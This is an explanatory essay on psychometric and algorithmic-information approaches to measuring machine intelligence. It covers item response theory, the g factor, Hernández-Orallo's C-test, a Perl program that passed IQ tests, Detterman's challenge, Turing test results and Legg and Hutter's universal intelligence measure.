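# Hernández-Orallo's psychometric approach to measuring machine intelligence, and its wide notion of behaviour

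## What psychometrics measures and what counts as behaviour

José Hernández-Orallo is a computer scientist, Director of Research at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge and a professor at the Universitat Politècnica de València. Since the late 1990s he has worked on measuring the intelligence of machines, people and animals with one set of behavioural tests. He takes many of his tools from psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement.

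Hernández-Orallo uses a wide notion of behaviour. In the *Preface* (2017) to his book *The Measure of All Minds*, he proposes to measure the "behavioural features" of any interactive system, and he counts personality traits and cognitive processing among them. Behaviour in this sense includes both a system's outward acts and the traits and processing behind them, such as how cautious it tends to be, how fast it works or how much it can hold in memory. The philosopher Dimitri Coelho Mollo (2022) notes this breadth in a footnote in *Intelligent Behaviour*, but he considers only overt behaviour, which is what an observer can record a system doing.

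Testers assessed skill and conduct together long before psychometrics had a name. The oldest accounts of formal testing come from China, some three thousand years ago, where examiners tested candidates for public office on "six skills", "six conducts" and "six virtues", as Hernández-Orallo recounts in the book's chapter *The Evaluation of Human Behaviour* (2017). Whether conduct and skill belong in one measurement depends partly on how a tester draws conclusions about a test-taker from their answers.

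### From answers to traits

The smallest unit of a test is the item, a single question or task with a rule for scoring the response. Testers rarely care about one item for its own sake. Someone who sets a number series to continue wants to learn about reasoning, and reasoning is a latent trait: a property that nobody observes directly and that the tester infers from many responses. (Psychologists also use the word "construct".)

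Inferring traits is useful because they carry over to new tasks. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), which Hernández-Orallo co-wrote, uses spatial reasoning as an example. A driving test can show whether a program can drive a car, but to predict how it will cope with an unfamiliar building, a rotated shape and a blueprint for an engine, a measure of spatial reasoning is more useful than a score on any one of those tasks.

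The quality of such a prediction depends on the test, which psychometricians judge by its reliability and validity. A reliable test gives much the same result when the same subjects take it again, when they take an equivalent version, or when another rater marks the answers, and scores on its items are consistent with one another. Validity is the degree to which the test measures what its makers say it measures. A numerical reasoning test with difficultly worded questions may rank people the same way every time and still, in large part, measure reading ability. To check validity, testers look at whether the scores correlate with measures of related traits but not with measures of unrelated ones, and whether they predict something outside the test, such as grades or job performance.

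Wang and colleagues warn that a test can pass these checks for people and fail them for machines. Reversing the order of the questions in a personality questionnaire changes a person's answers little, but may change a language model's substantially. Psychologists use processing speed as one indicator of intelligence because, in people, it tends to go with high cognitive ability. Using it for language models raises a problem of validity, since small models typically run faster than large ones without being more intelligent. This matters for the wide notion of behaviour because an observer can time any system, but the timing may indicate different things in different kinds of system.

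A raw score means little until the tester has something to compare it with. In norming, the tester gives the test to a large reference group and reports each score by its place in that group. The intelligence quotient (IQ) was originally mental age divided by actual age, multiplied by 100. Modern IQ tests instead convert raw scores to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, which puts about two thirds of people between 85 and 115. If the reference group's raw scores have a standard deviation of 10, the same 60 correct answers give an IQ of 115 when the group averages 50 and an IQ of 100 when it averages 60.

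Norming deals with one test at a time. Early in the twentieth century Charles Spearman drew attention to a pattern across many tests: people who do well on almost any mental test tend to do well on the rest, whether the task is to find synonyms, repeat digits or compose figures from pieces. Spearman put this down to a general factor, *g*. In the simplest version, a person's standardised score on test *j* is

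score_j = λ_j · g + e_j

where the loading λ_j is the strength of the test's dependence on *g*, and e_j covers whatever is peculiar to that test. If the e terms are unrelated to each other and to *g*, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 correlate at 0.48. Factor analysis works in the opposite direction. It starts from the observed correlations and looks for the loadings that best reproduce them. In people, *g* typically accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the differences between individuals on a given cognitive test.

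Psychologists disagree about what *g* is. Some think it is a real property of the mind that causes good performance. Others treat it as an index that summarises scores but has no causal force. According to process-overlap theory, for instance, different tests draw on some of the same attention and control processes, and that overlap is enough to make the scores correlate. A general factor follows mathematically whenever all the correlations are positive, so extracting one adds no evidence beyond the correlations themselves. Both camps can extract the same *g* from the same answers, so it is hard to tell from test scores alone what produces them. *g* also describes a group, because these correlations come from differences between subjects and can't be calculated for a subject tested alone.

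### A model for a single answer

The older way of scoring, classical test theory, adds up the correct answers, so that a hard item earns no more than an easy one. Most AI benchmarks worked this way when Wang and colleagues wrote. Item response theory models each answer separately. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, use its two-parameter form for AI systems:

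P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here P is the chance that the subject succeeds on the item, θ is the subject's ability, and b is the item's difficulty, measured on the same scale as ability. The item's discrimination, a, is a positive number that sets how sharply P rises as ability passes difficulty.

Suppose an item has a = 1 and b = 0. For a subject at θ = 0, the exponential term is 1 and P = 1/2. For a subject at θ = 2, the term is exp(−2), about 0.135, and P is about 0.88. On a harder item with b = 2, P falls to 0.50 for the subject at θ = 2 and to 0.12 for the subject at θ = 0. The difficulty b is thus the ability at which a subject succeeds half the time. If the first item had a = 2, the subject at θ = 2 would have a 0.98 chance of success while the subject at θ = 0 stayed at 0.50, so the item would separate them better.

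Plotting P against ability for one item gives an S-shaped item characteristic curve. One can also plot a single subject's success against item difficulty. That curve describes the subject instead of the item, and it falls as difficulty increases.

A simpler version, the Rasch or one-parameter model, gives every item the same slope, fixed at 1 in the form that *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) describes. Real items seldom have equal slopes. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports fitting item response models to eight AI benchmarks. Within each benchmark, the slopes varied roughly tenfold between items, and statistical tests rejected the assumption of equal slopes on all eight.

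The tester has to estimate all of these parameters from a table of successes and failures. Suppose two items have a = 1 and difficulties of 0 and 2, and a subject solves the easier one and fails the harder. If the subject's ability θ were 0, the chance of that pair of results would be 0.50 × 0.88, or 0.44. The chance is also 0.44 at θ = 2. It is highest at θ = 1, where it is 0.73 × 0.73, or 0.53, so 1 is the best estimate of the subject's ability. In practice, an algorithm estimates both the abilities and the item parameters from the same table.

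If a subject solves every item, its ability θ has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate, because the likelihood keeps growing as θ grows. The usual remedy, which *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* also adopts, is to assume in advance that abilities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

According to Wang and colleagues, the model has several advantages over adding up marks. It predicts success on items the subject has never seen, if their difficulty has been estimated. It can be used to compare systems that took different items, which helps when old items have leaked into training data. It also lets a computer choose the next item to suit the subject's estimated level, which shortens the test.

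Item response theory still depends on a reference group. Adding 5 to every ability θ and every difficulty b leaves every probability of success P unchanged, so the formula does not fix a zero point. The usual procedure sets zero at the group's average, so an ability of 2 means roughly two standard deviations above the average of whoever took the test. This population-based measurement works tolerably for people, who make up a fairly natural population. It is less clear what the population should be for AI systems, and one of the questions in Hernández-Orallo's book is whether anyone can define difficulty without a particular population.

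### The best a subject can do and what it usually does

A low estimate of ability is informative only if the subject was trying. Ability tests therefore push people to do their best, using a time limit, strict rules and often the prospect of a job or a university place. Personality tests instead measure how a person usually behaves when the situation leaves some choice. Ackerman (2018), in *The Search for Personality–Intelligence Relations*, credits the psychologist Lee Cronbach with this distinction between maximal performance and typical behaviour.

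Kyllonen and Kell (2018), in *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, describe two people. One is talkative and assertive in most everyday situations. The other is only moderately so, but can outdo the first when the occasion calls for it. Psychologists would normally call the first person more extraverted, because personality scores summarise what people typically do. If the trait were skill at solving equations, they would rank the second person higher.

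Researchers therefore measure ability and personality differently. A correct solution is a sample of the ability being tested, since the subject has just done what the tester wants to know about. An hour of testing can't show a person's habits over several years, so personality researchers mostly ask people to describe themselves. A self-description is only an indirect sign of those habits, though it captures part of the truth. Kyllonen and Kell cite correlations of 0.29 to 0.41 between people's reports of their own personality and observers' reports.

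Ability and personality also differ in whether more is better. Ackerman sees no reason to expect higher ability to go with poorer functioning. With a trait such as introversion-extraversion, both extremes can cause trouble, and the best level may lie in between. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, apply this contrast to AI. They distinguish capabilities from propensities, which are tendencies to act in a certain way. More of a capability never lowers the chance of success on a task, but a system can have too much or too little of a propensity.

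In Ackerman and Heggestad's meta-analysis of 135 studies, the estimated correlations between personality traits and intellectual abilities rarely exceeded 0.20, which might suggest that personality has little to do with measuring intelligence. But Kyllonen and Kell argue that such correlations reflect differences in method as much as differences between traits, because researchers nearly always measure ability with problems and personality with rating scales. Researchers could also measure ability by asking people to rate the statement "I understand complex ideas", and persistence by watching how long people keep working at a dull task.

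They also show that each trait affects tests of the other. An engineer with a doctorate who sees no point in a low-stakes mathematics test may hand in a blank sheet, as may someone who knows no mathematics. Their overt behaviour is identical, so the tester has to make an assumption about effort to treat the sheet as a measure of ability. A single record of outward acts, taken under one set of conditions, therefore supports more than one account of the subject. This does not refute the narrow notion of behaviour, because a tester could offer a reward or record response times, and the two people would then probably differ in ways that any observer could see.

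### The Turing test

The Turing test, the best-known behavioural test for machines, has no calibrated items and no scale of ability. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In most later versions, the interrogator talks to a person and a machine and tries to identify the person. Because the messages are typed, the interrogator can't judge by looks or voice, and nobody inspects the machine's internal workings.

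In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. After a pause of about 30 seconds, the reply is 105621, although the correct answer is 105721. Whether or not Turing intended the error, a machine that replied instantly and correctly would have revealed that it was a machine. An observer can record the pause, but it is also a clue to processing, so even this test does not entirely separate behaviour from processing.

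Turing saw that using humans as the standard was a weakness of his test, because a machine might do something that should be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called this objection very strong, and replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine can play the game well. Failing the test therefore shows little about whether a machine can think, though passing may count for something. Coelho Mollo, who calls the test "influential but problematic", suggests that AI research may have inherited from it the habit of treating human intelligence as the benchmark without saying what intelligence is.

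Machines can now pass the Turing test. In experiments by Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen with nearly 500 participants, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when a prompt told it to adopt a particular human character, and 36 per cent of the time without that prompt, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. The prompt changed how the model presented itself but did not retrain it, so the difference looks more like a shift in typical behaviour than in ability. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, scored 23 per cent and the far more capable GPT-4o scored 21 per cent, which is odd if the test is meant as a scale of intelligence. Bergen thinks the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

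The outcome also depends on the judges. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran the test in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2 and expected the model to fail, because training data contains less Finnish than English. In the final verdicts, 17 of 36 judges identified the human correctly, 16 chose wrongly and 3 were undecided. The sample is too small to rule out a modest ability to tell the human from the model. Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, and when they relied on language they were wrong more often than right. Judges who expected a chatbot to write slang might have identified the same model correctly.

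## Tests built from the complexity of patterns, and why IQ tests fail for machines (1998 to 2012)

In 1998 Hernández-Orallo and N. Minaya-Collado proposed the C-test, where C stands for comprehension. It does not rely on human judges, as a Turing test does, or on human test-takers to set the zero point of its scale, as an IQ test does. It looks like the letter-series part of an ordinary IQ test, but a computer generates the series, and the difficulty of each one comes from a mathematical definition instead of from how many people get it wrong.

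The definition comes from algorithmic information theory, a branch of computer science that measures the information in an object by the length of the programs that can produce it.

### Measuring a pattern by its shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, write it as follows (David Dowe is a computer scientist at Monash University in Australia):

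K_U(x) = the smallest l(p) such that U(p) = x

Here x is the string, p is a program, l(p) is the program's length in bits, and U is the machine or programming language that runs it.

The string 1010101010101010 can be produced by a short instruction, "print 10 eight times". If the string went on for a million digits, only the number in the instruction would change. The shortest program for a record of a million coin tosses, by contrast, almost certainly has to contain more or less the whole record. Low complexity relative to length is therefore a sign of a pattern.

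The value of K depends on U, since one language may have a single command for something that takes many lines in another. Any general-purpose machine can run a fixed-length translator for any other, so the values for two machines differ by at most a constant that is the same for every string. This constant hardly matters for long strings, but the series in a test are only about ten letters long, so the choice of machine can matter a good deal.

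A bigger practical problem is that no program can compute K for every string. The search for the shortest program would include candidates that never stop running, and there is no general way to tell them from candidates that are merely slow. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a variant, Kt, that adds a charge for running time:

Kt_U(x) = the smallest value of l(p) + log₂ time(U, p, x)

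Time means the number of computation steps, so a faster computer doesn't make a string simpler. Suppose a 10-bit program produces a string in 1,024 steps, and a 14-bit program produces it in 16. The base-2 logarithms of the step counts are 10 and 4, so the totals are 20 and 18. If no other program produces the string, K is 10, from the shorter program, and Kt is 18, from the faster one. Kt is computable because the time term limits how long each program has to be run. Once someone has found a program with a total of 18, they can abandon any other as soon as its total passes 18.

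Kt also works well as a measure of difficulty. Levin devised a search method that tries all programs and gives the shorter ones more running time. This search takes roughly 2 to the power Kt steps to find a program that produces the string, so each extra unit of Kt roughly doubles the number of steps.

### How the C-test works

Hernández-Orallo defined intelligence as the ability to comprehend, and comprehension as finding the predominant pattern in the evidence. A letter series is convenient evidence because a subject who has found the pattern can name the next letter.

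A general-purpose machine generates the candidate series, and each series has a difficulty, k, which is a variant of Kt. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, describe k as basically the number of instructions in the shortest program that generates the series. Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *C-tests revisited*, points out that the task and its solution are the same in this test, because the subject has to find the rule that produced the letters. One number can therefore describe both.

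Many candidate series are ambiguous, such as a, b, d. If the step between letters grows by one each time, the next letter is g. If the letter's place in the alphabet doubles each time (1, 2, 4), the next letter is h. Both rules are short, and a subject who gives either answer has found a real pattern. The C-test therefore keeps a series only if no other pattern of similar complexity competes with its shortest one. The comparison covers only "projectible" patterns, which account for every letter without exceptions.

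This condition also makes k less dependent on the choice of machine. If the two best explanations of a series were almost equally long, rewriting them in another programming language might change which one is shorter, and therefore which answer is correct. That is less likely when one is much shorter than the other. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe accept that the condition reduces both problems without completely solving them.

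The series a, d, g, j is an easy one, with k = 9. Each letter comes three places after the one before, so the next is m. A program that generates it needs little more than a starting letter, a step of three and an instruction to repeat.

A harder series, with k = 12, is a, a, z, c, y, e, x. The steps between neighbouring letters look erratic until the solver separates the odd positions from the even ones. The odd positions read a, z, y, x, moving back one letter at a time and wrapping round from a to z. The even positions read a, c, e, moving forward two letters at a time. The eighth letter is in an even position, so the answer is g. A program for this series has to store two current letters, apply a different step to each and alternate between them.

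For the test itself, the testers draw the same number of series at random from each level of difficulty. The score, in the form that Hernández-Orallo gives in the 2015 paper, is

score = sum over all difficulties h of: h^e × (share of series solved at difficulty h)

where h is the same difficulty as k, and the exponent e sets how much extra credit the harder series earn. Suppose one subject solves every series at difficulty 7 and none at 14, while another solves none at 7 and half of those at 14. Counting only these two levels, the scores are 1 and 0.5 if e = 0, because all difficulties then have equal weight. If e = 1, both subjects score 7. If e = 2, the scores are 49 and 98. The choice of e can therefore reverse a ranking, and a plot of the share solved at each difficulty (the subject's characteristic curve) gives a fuller picture than the total.

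This score counts only one kind of behaviour, the letter that the subject gives. At about the same time, Dowe and the philosopher Alan Hájek proposed that a machine should pass the Turing test and also have a compressed representation of the subject under discussion. Their proposal was partly aimed at John Searle's "Chinese room", a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in it by following a rulebook. A machine that merely looked up stored replies would fail the extra requirement. Dowe and Hájek called their proposal "non-behavioural", although Hernández-Orallo and Dowe later qualified the label with "arguably". Whether the label fits depends on how the tester checks for compression. If the tester sets compression exercises and marks the answers, the evidence is still overt behaviour.

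### The trial on people

Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado tried the C-test on people, using series with difficulties from 7 to 14. They chose this range because series below 7 seemed trivial to them and series above 14 seemed very hard. The participants also took standard IQ tests.

People solved fewer series as k increased, and their C-test results correlated strongly with their IQ results. It is hard to say how strongly, because Dowe and Hernández-Orallo give neither a correlation coefficient nor the number of people tested. They admit to "the limitations of an amateur experimentation procedure", and Hernández-Orallo (2016) still calls the results preliminary in *AI Evaluation*.

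The correlation with IQ is not very surprising, because many IQ tests already include series completion and people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concede that many other difficult tasks would have correlated with IQ too. The link between k and success is more interesting, because nobody used human results to calculate k. This link gave some evidence that, at least for one type of item, a tester can define difficulty without a reference group and still roughly match what people find hard.

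None of this validated the C-test for machines, because only people had taken it. Hernández-Orallo planned to give it to other kinds of system, but he changed his plan because of a student project.

### A small program with an average IQ

Sanghi and Dowe (2003), in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, describe a Perl program of about 960 lines. Pritika Sanghi wrote it as a third-year undergraduate, in a quarter of a semester's work. Sanghi and Dowe had noticed that IQ tests reuse the same few question formats, and the program had a separate routine for each format it could handle rather than a general method of reasoning.

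The program first looked for keywords. A word such as "which" or "insert" together with "number" or "sequence" indicated a series question. It then checked the series against a list of common rules, such as a constant difference, a constant ratio, powers, or the Fibonacci rule, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. For 3, 6, 12, 24 the constant ratio fits, and the program would answer 48. Another routine filled in missing parts of words. To find two letters that complete "wi.." and begin "..nt", it searched a list of 25,143 words until it found a pair that fit, such as "wise" and "sent".

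Most questions had to be rewritten by hand before the program could read them. It couldn't handle pictures, odd-one-out questions or several other common formats. When it couldn't process a question with n possible answers, Sanghi and Dowe gave it 1/n of a mark, the average result of guessing.

Its scores on 12 tests were as follows.

| Test | Program's IQ score | Stated human average |
|---|---|---|
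| Eysenck (eight tests) | 95 to 112.5 | 90 to 110 |
| A.C.E. | 108 | 100 |
| Testedich.de | 84 | 100 |
| I.Q. test from Norway | 60 | 100 |
| I.Q. Test Labs | 59 | 80 to 120 |

The program averaged 96.27 over all 12 tests, which is why it is described as about average. But eight of the tests were by the psychologist Hans Eysenck, and on those it averaged about 106. If the Eysenck tests count as one, the overall average falls to about 83. The program's best and worst results were also more than 50 points apart, which would be very odd in a person. According to Sanghi and Dowe, it did well on tests heavy in mathematics and pattern recognition and badly on those that required general knowledge or an understanding of language.

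Even so, the result was awkward for the C-test, because the same program could solve some C-test series of high complexity and overall scored slightly better than people did. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo write that a "fatal torpedo" had hit their research plan.

The mathematics of the C-test was still correct, but the inference from solving series to being intelligent failed. The difficulty k reflects how hard a rule is to find when the search starts from nothing. Sanghi and Dowe already knew which families of rules tend to appear in such tests, so their program had only a short list to check. A person who had never seen a letter series and a program with the rules built in could both answer g to the harder series above, and nobody could tell from the answer alone how either had found it.

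Testers can still distinguish the program from a person without inspecting its code, by sampling a wider range of overt behaviour. Sanghi and Dowe expected the program to fail any test that departed from the usual formats, because it would not recognise the questions, whereas a person would very probably understand most of them. They also pointed out that giving an IQ test requires little intelligence, since the examiner works through a fixed list and ignores earlier answers. The interrogator in a Turing test can follow up a suspicious reply, which makes the test harder to prepare for.

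Hernández-Orallo took the result as a sign that the C-test covered only part of intelligence. In 2000 he had already suggested an interactive version, which would give exercises one at a time and follow each guess with the correct answer or a reward. That idea leads towards tests that average a system's rewards over many environments.

### Detterman's challenge

Some AI researchers did accept IQ tests as a standard. In the same year as the Perl program, Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski proposed "psychometric AI", a research programme for building systems that do well on all established and validated tests of intelligence and mental ability. They held that a system is intelligent if and only if it excels at such tests.

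A similar proposal came from psychology in 2011, just after IBM's Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Douglas Detterman, the editor of the journal *Intelligence*, challenged Watson, and AI in general, to take an IQ test. He offered to have the journal's editorial board and members of the International Society for Intelligence Research assemble a unique set of tests that would give the computer an actual IQ score. The challenge had two levels, and programmers could know the types of test in advance only at the first. Only a computer that passed the second level "could be said to be truly intelligent". Detterman doubted that anyone would take up the challenge soon.

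Dowe and Hernández-Orallo replied in the same journal. They agreed with Detterman on several points, and considered IQ tests a better guide to machine intelligence than chess or quiz shows, and more practical and informative than the Turing test. But they pointed out that a program had passed some IQ tests eight years earlier, and nobody thought it was intelligent.

Detterman meant his second level to deal with programs of this kind. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo argued that the Perl program had come fairly close to that level, because it passed tests its author had not seen. That is generous, because the formats were familiar even if the questions were new. In 2016 Hernández-Orallo conceded that the results reached only the first level.

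Their main objection to the second level concerns who chooses the tests. Experts could assemble a set of questions that most people pass and the Perl program fails, but someone would then improve the program, and the experts would have to find new questions. Websites have the same problem with CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that visitors must read to prove they are human. Designers choose a CAPTCHA because people can solve it and current programs can't, and they replace it when programs catch up. A set of IQ questions chosen this way would separate people from the machines of the day, but it would have no particular connection with intelligence.

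This objection applies to a battery that its makers keep adjusting in response to machines. If Detterman's board had fixed its tests in advance, choosing them only for how well they test people, the comparison with CAPTCHAs would have been much weaker. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo have another argument that would still apply.

### Why a valid test for people may measure something else in a program

An IQ test samples a few narrow skills, such as continuing a series or completing a word. It can measure something broader in people because those skills correlate with many others, so a person who is good at number series will probably also be good at learning a new job. Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues point out in *Turing Tests with Turing Machines* that this correlation may not hold outside the human population. Sanghi and Dowe's program was good at number series but could do almost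 nothing else.

Spearman, who introduced the general factor *g*, argued that any task can measure intelligence, whatever its content, if performance on it correlates with *g*. He called this principle the indifference of the indicator. The principle does not help in testing machines, because a correlation requires a population, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo see no natural population of machines. They call the notion of an average machine "ridiculous". A machine can show any behaviour that a computer can produce, and the range of existing machines keeps changing, so it is not clear that a *g* factor for machines exists. Insa Cabrera (2011), in *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, makes the same objection to the "machine intelligence quotient" that some engineers had proposed.

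A tester could try to get round this by applying each task's *g* loading in people to machines, but those loadings were a poor guide to which tasks would be hard for machines. Tasks with low loadings would count as specialised, so one would expect machines to master them first. Arithmetic fits the prediction, since its loading in people is relatively low and computers are very good at it. But series completion has a very high loading, and a 960-line Perl program could handle it. Reading distorted letters presumably has a very low loading, since people do it without thinking, yet it was hard enough for the programs of 2012 that websites used it to keep them out.

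Item difficulty has the same problem, because item response theory bases its scale on the results of a group. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo note that one can write a program that fails the easy items and solves the hard ones. No single ability estimate describes such a program well. If a tester included many such programs in the reference group, the difficulty ranking of the items would change. They therefore preferred a measure of difficulty like k, which comes from the item itself. An intrinsic scale stays the same whoever takes the test, though the C-test had shown that it can't prevent a specialised program from scoring well.

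Ordinary IQ tests also omit abilities that nearly all people share, because an item that every adult solves doesn't distinguish one adult from another. Some of these abilities appear only in tests for small children, people with intellectual disabilities or animals. Most IQ tests assume that the subject can read the instructions. Taking such abilities for granted does little harm when the subjects are people, but a machine may lack them. The Perl program's IQ scores, for example, don't reflect that someone had to rewrite the questions for it.

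Hernández-Orallo also asks whether reaction time when choosing between options, which correlates with intelligence in people, would do so in machines. Speed may well count as a behavioural feature in his wide sense, but testers have to establish its link with intelligence again for each kind of subject, including language models.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concluded that a test for an unknown machine must be universal, meaning valid for people, animals, machines and groups of any of these. They did not want such tests to replace IQ tests for people. When testers know what kind of subject they are testing, they can use whatever instrument suits it best, and for some machines they "could even inspect their programs". So in 2012 Hernández-Orallo regarded behavioural testing as the general method for subjects about which the tester knows nothing, and did not object to inspecting a machine's program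 when that was possible. A universal test takes longer to give a precise result because it can assume less about its subject.

### From the Perl program to language models

Researchers went on writing programs to solve IQ tests. Gizmag reported that programs for non-verbal problems generally scored below 100, but that Claes Strannegård, a researcher in Gothenburg, had made a breakthrough with a smarter design. Its article gives an example of a series that does not belong in such a test: 2, 7, 1, 8. The next number is 2 because these are the first digits of the constant *e*, but someone who doesn't recognise them has little to reason from.

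Unlike the Perl program, language models can read a question in its ordinary wording, without a separate routine for each format. A high IQ score would therefore be harder to dismiss as the work of a programmer who knew the question types. But Hernández-Orallo notes that publishers keep professional IQ tests secret because people could otherwise practise on them. A model trained on large amounts of public text may already have been trained on published questions and many imitations of them, so its score could reflect knowledge rather than reasoning.

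Language models also bear on the argument about populations, because there are now enough of them to calculate correlations. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) report that the models' capabilities are related to one another, somewhat as people's are. The paper's subtitle mentions two possible readings, general intelligence and achievement, which is psychologists' term for what someone has learned, as distinct from the ability to deal with new problems. It is hard to tell from correlations between tests which reading is right, because a model trained on more text with more computing power might improve on every test at once for either reason. The models are also all one kind of machine, so a *g* factor found among them need not apply to a robot or a chess program.

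Other researchers have since returned to complexity as a basis for tests. In *SuperARC* (2026), Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues present a test for leading AI models based on the mathematics of randomness and optimal inference. Like the C-test, it uses problems of increasing complexity. They call it "human-agnostic" and contrast it with tests that rely on human-centred questions and expected answers, which is close to the complaint that Dowe and Hernández-Orallo made about IQ tests in 2012. Such a test doesn't need a human reference group, but its scores may not carry over to other tasks. What happened with the C-test and the Perl program is a reason to check that directly.

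## Intelligence as average success across many environments (2007 to 2011)

The C-test only asks its subjects to continue a series. The computer scientists Legg and Hutter saw this as its main fault in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), although they knew of no other formal definition of intelligence that had produced a usable test. A static test like this sets one-off problems and doesn't directly measure learning, so a fast learner with little schooling may do badly on it.

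In a dynamic test, the tester sets a problem, tells the subject how good the attempt was, and then sets another to see whether the subject improves. Psychologists had tried this with people, but it takes a lot of the tester's time and gives the tester more chances to bias the result. Legg and Hutter pointed out that when the subject is a machine, a program can do the tester's job.

Interactive tasks also draw on more abilities than a letter series, where nothing the subject does affects which letters come next. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe note that when actions have consequences, the subject has to plan as well as predict, and also needs attention and memory.

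Researchers who study animals cannot explain a task to a dog, so they reward the behaviour they want. Legg and Hutter adopted the same method for machines, which may not understand language either. They acknowledged the drawback that a subject that earns little reward may be unable to do the task or may not have worked out what the task is.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter took their framework from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. They call the subject an "agent" and the task an "environment". At each step the environment sends the agent an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins the best guess is always one, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased,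 an agent that keeps count can learn to do better.

After comparing definitions of intelligence by psychologists, Legg and Hutter settled on an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for it is

Υ(π) = sum over all environments μ of: 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and Υ (upsilon) is its "universal intelligence". V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment μ, and K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

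The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth, which would count as a wrong answer on an intelligence test. Legg and Hutter wanted to reward agents that make the simpler assumption.

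Suppose there were only three environments, with the invented complexities below, and two agents. One agent is a simple learning program that records which actions have led to rewards. The other plays perfect chess and does almost nothing else.

| Environment | K | Weight | Learner's expected reward | Chess program's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep pressing one particular button | 2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
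| Alternate between two buttons | 4 | 0.0625 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Play chess | 8 | 0.0039 | 0 | 1 |

The learner scores 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.0625 × 0.6, or about 0.24. The chess program scores 0.025 + 0.006 + 0.004, or about 0.035, and its perfect chess adds less to that total than its poor performance at pressing one button.

Legg and Hutter reached the same verdict on Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, and ranked it below a basic learner that keeps a table. They ranked a learner with a longer memory higher, because it can discover that alternating brings rewards, and a learner that looks two rewards ahead higher still. They illustrate the value of looking ahead with a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward at every step, while climbing gives none until the agent slides down. Over two steps, climbing and then sliding gives about five times as much reward as resting, but an agent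 that considers only the next reward will stay at the bottom.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, weights each by its simplicity, and picks the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer can run it. Legg and Hutter did not know how people would rank. Much of the brain is specialised for human senses, so they wondered whether some learning algorithms might score higher than people.

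The measure depends entirely on overt behaviour. The philosopher Ned Block had imagined a machine that converses sensibly by looking up every reply in an enormous table, and many people would deny that such a machine is intelligent. Legg and Hutter call their approach "unabashedly functional" and reply that if a table succeeded across a huge range of environments, they would not care how it worked. Likewise, understanding and consciousness matter to them only if they affect performance. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe broadly accept these replies, but their own test also takes account of how long the agent takes to act, which Legg and Hutter's formula omits.

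### Why the definition is not a test

Legg and Hutter defined intelligence and left the test for later. They drew a comparison with randomness: mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity, although in practice anyone can check for only some regularities. If the definition were just a list of checks, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. They therefore preferred a strict definition with imperfect tests to a convenient one.

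The most obvious obstacle to a test is that nobody can calculate the score, because no program can compute K for every environment, there are infinitely many environments, and the agent may stay in each one forever.

The score also depends on the reference machine, which is the machine or programming language used to define K. Suppose a different language had a built-in command for chess but needed a long program for the one-button game, so that their complexities in the table were swapped. The learner's score would fall to about 0.04 and the chess program's would rise to about 0.26, reversing the ranking. The choice of language matters most for the environments with the shortest programs, which also carry most of the weight. Legg and Hutter suggest using only simple reference machines, and expect that switching between them would have little effect on highly intelligent agents. They admit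 that no one had found an elegant solution.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimate that the 16 or so environments with a complexity of 4 or less would carry about 95 per cent of the weight. A genius who was careless with simple things would therefore score badly. Many of the simplest environments are also useless for testing, such as one that always gives the same reward whatever the agent does.

High complexity doesn't guarantee difficulty either. An environment might need a long program because it contains a very hard puzzle that appears only after one particular sequence of *n* choices between two actions. An agent acting at random would have a 1 in 2^n chance of seeing the puzzle, and would otherwise find the environment easy.

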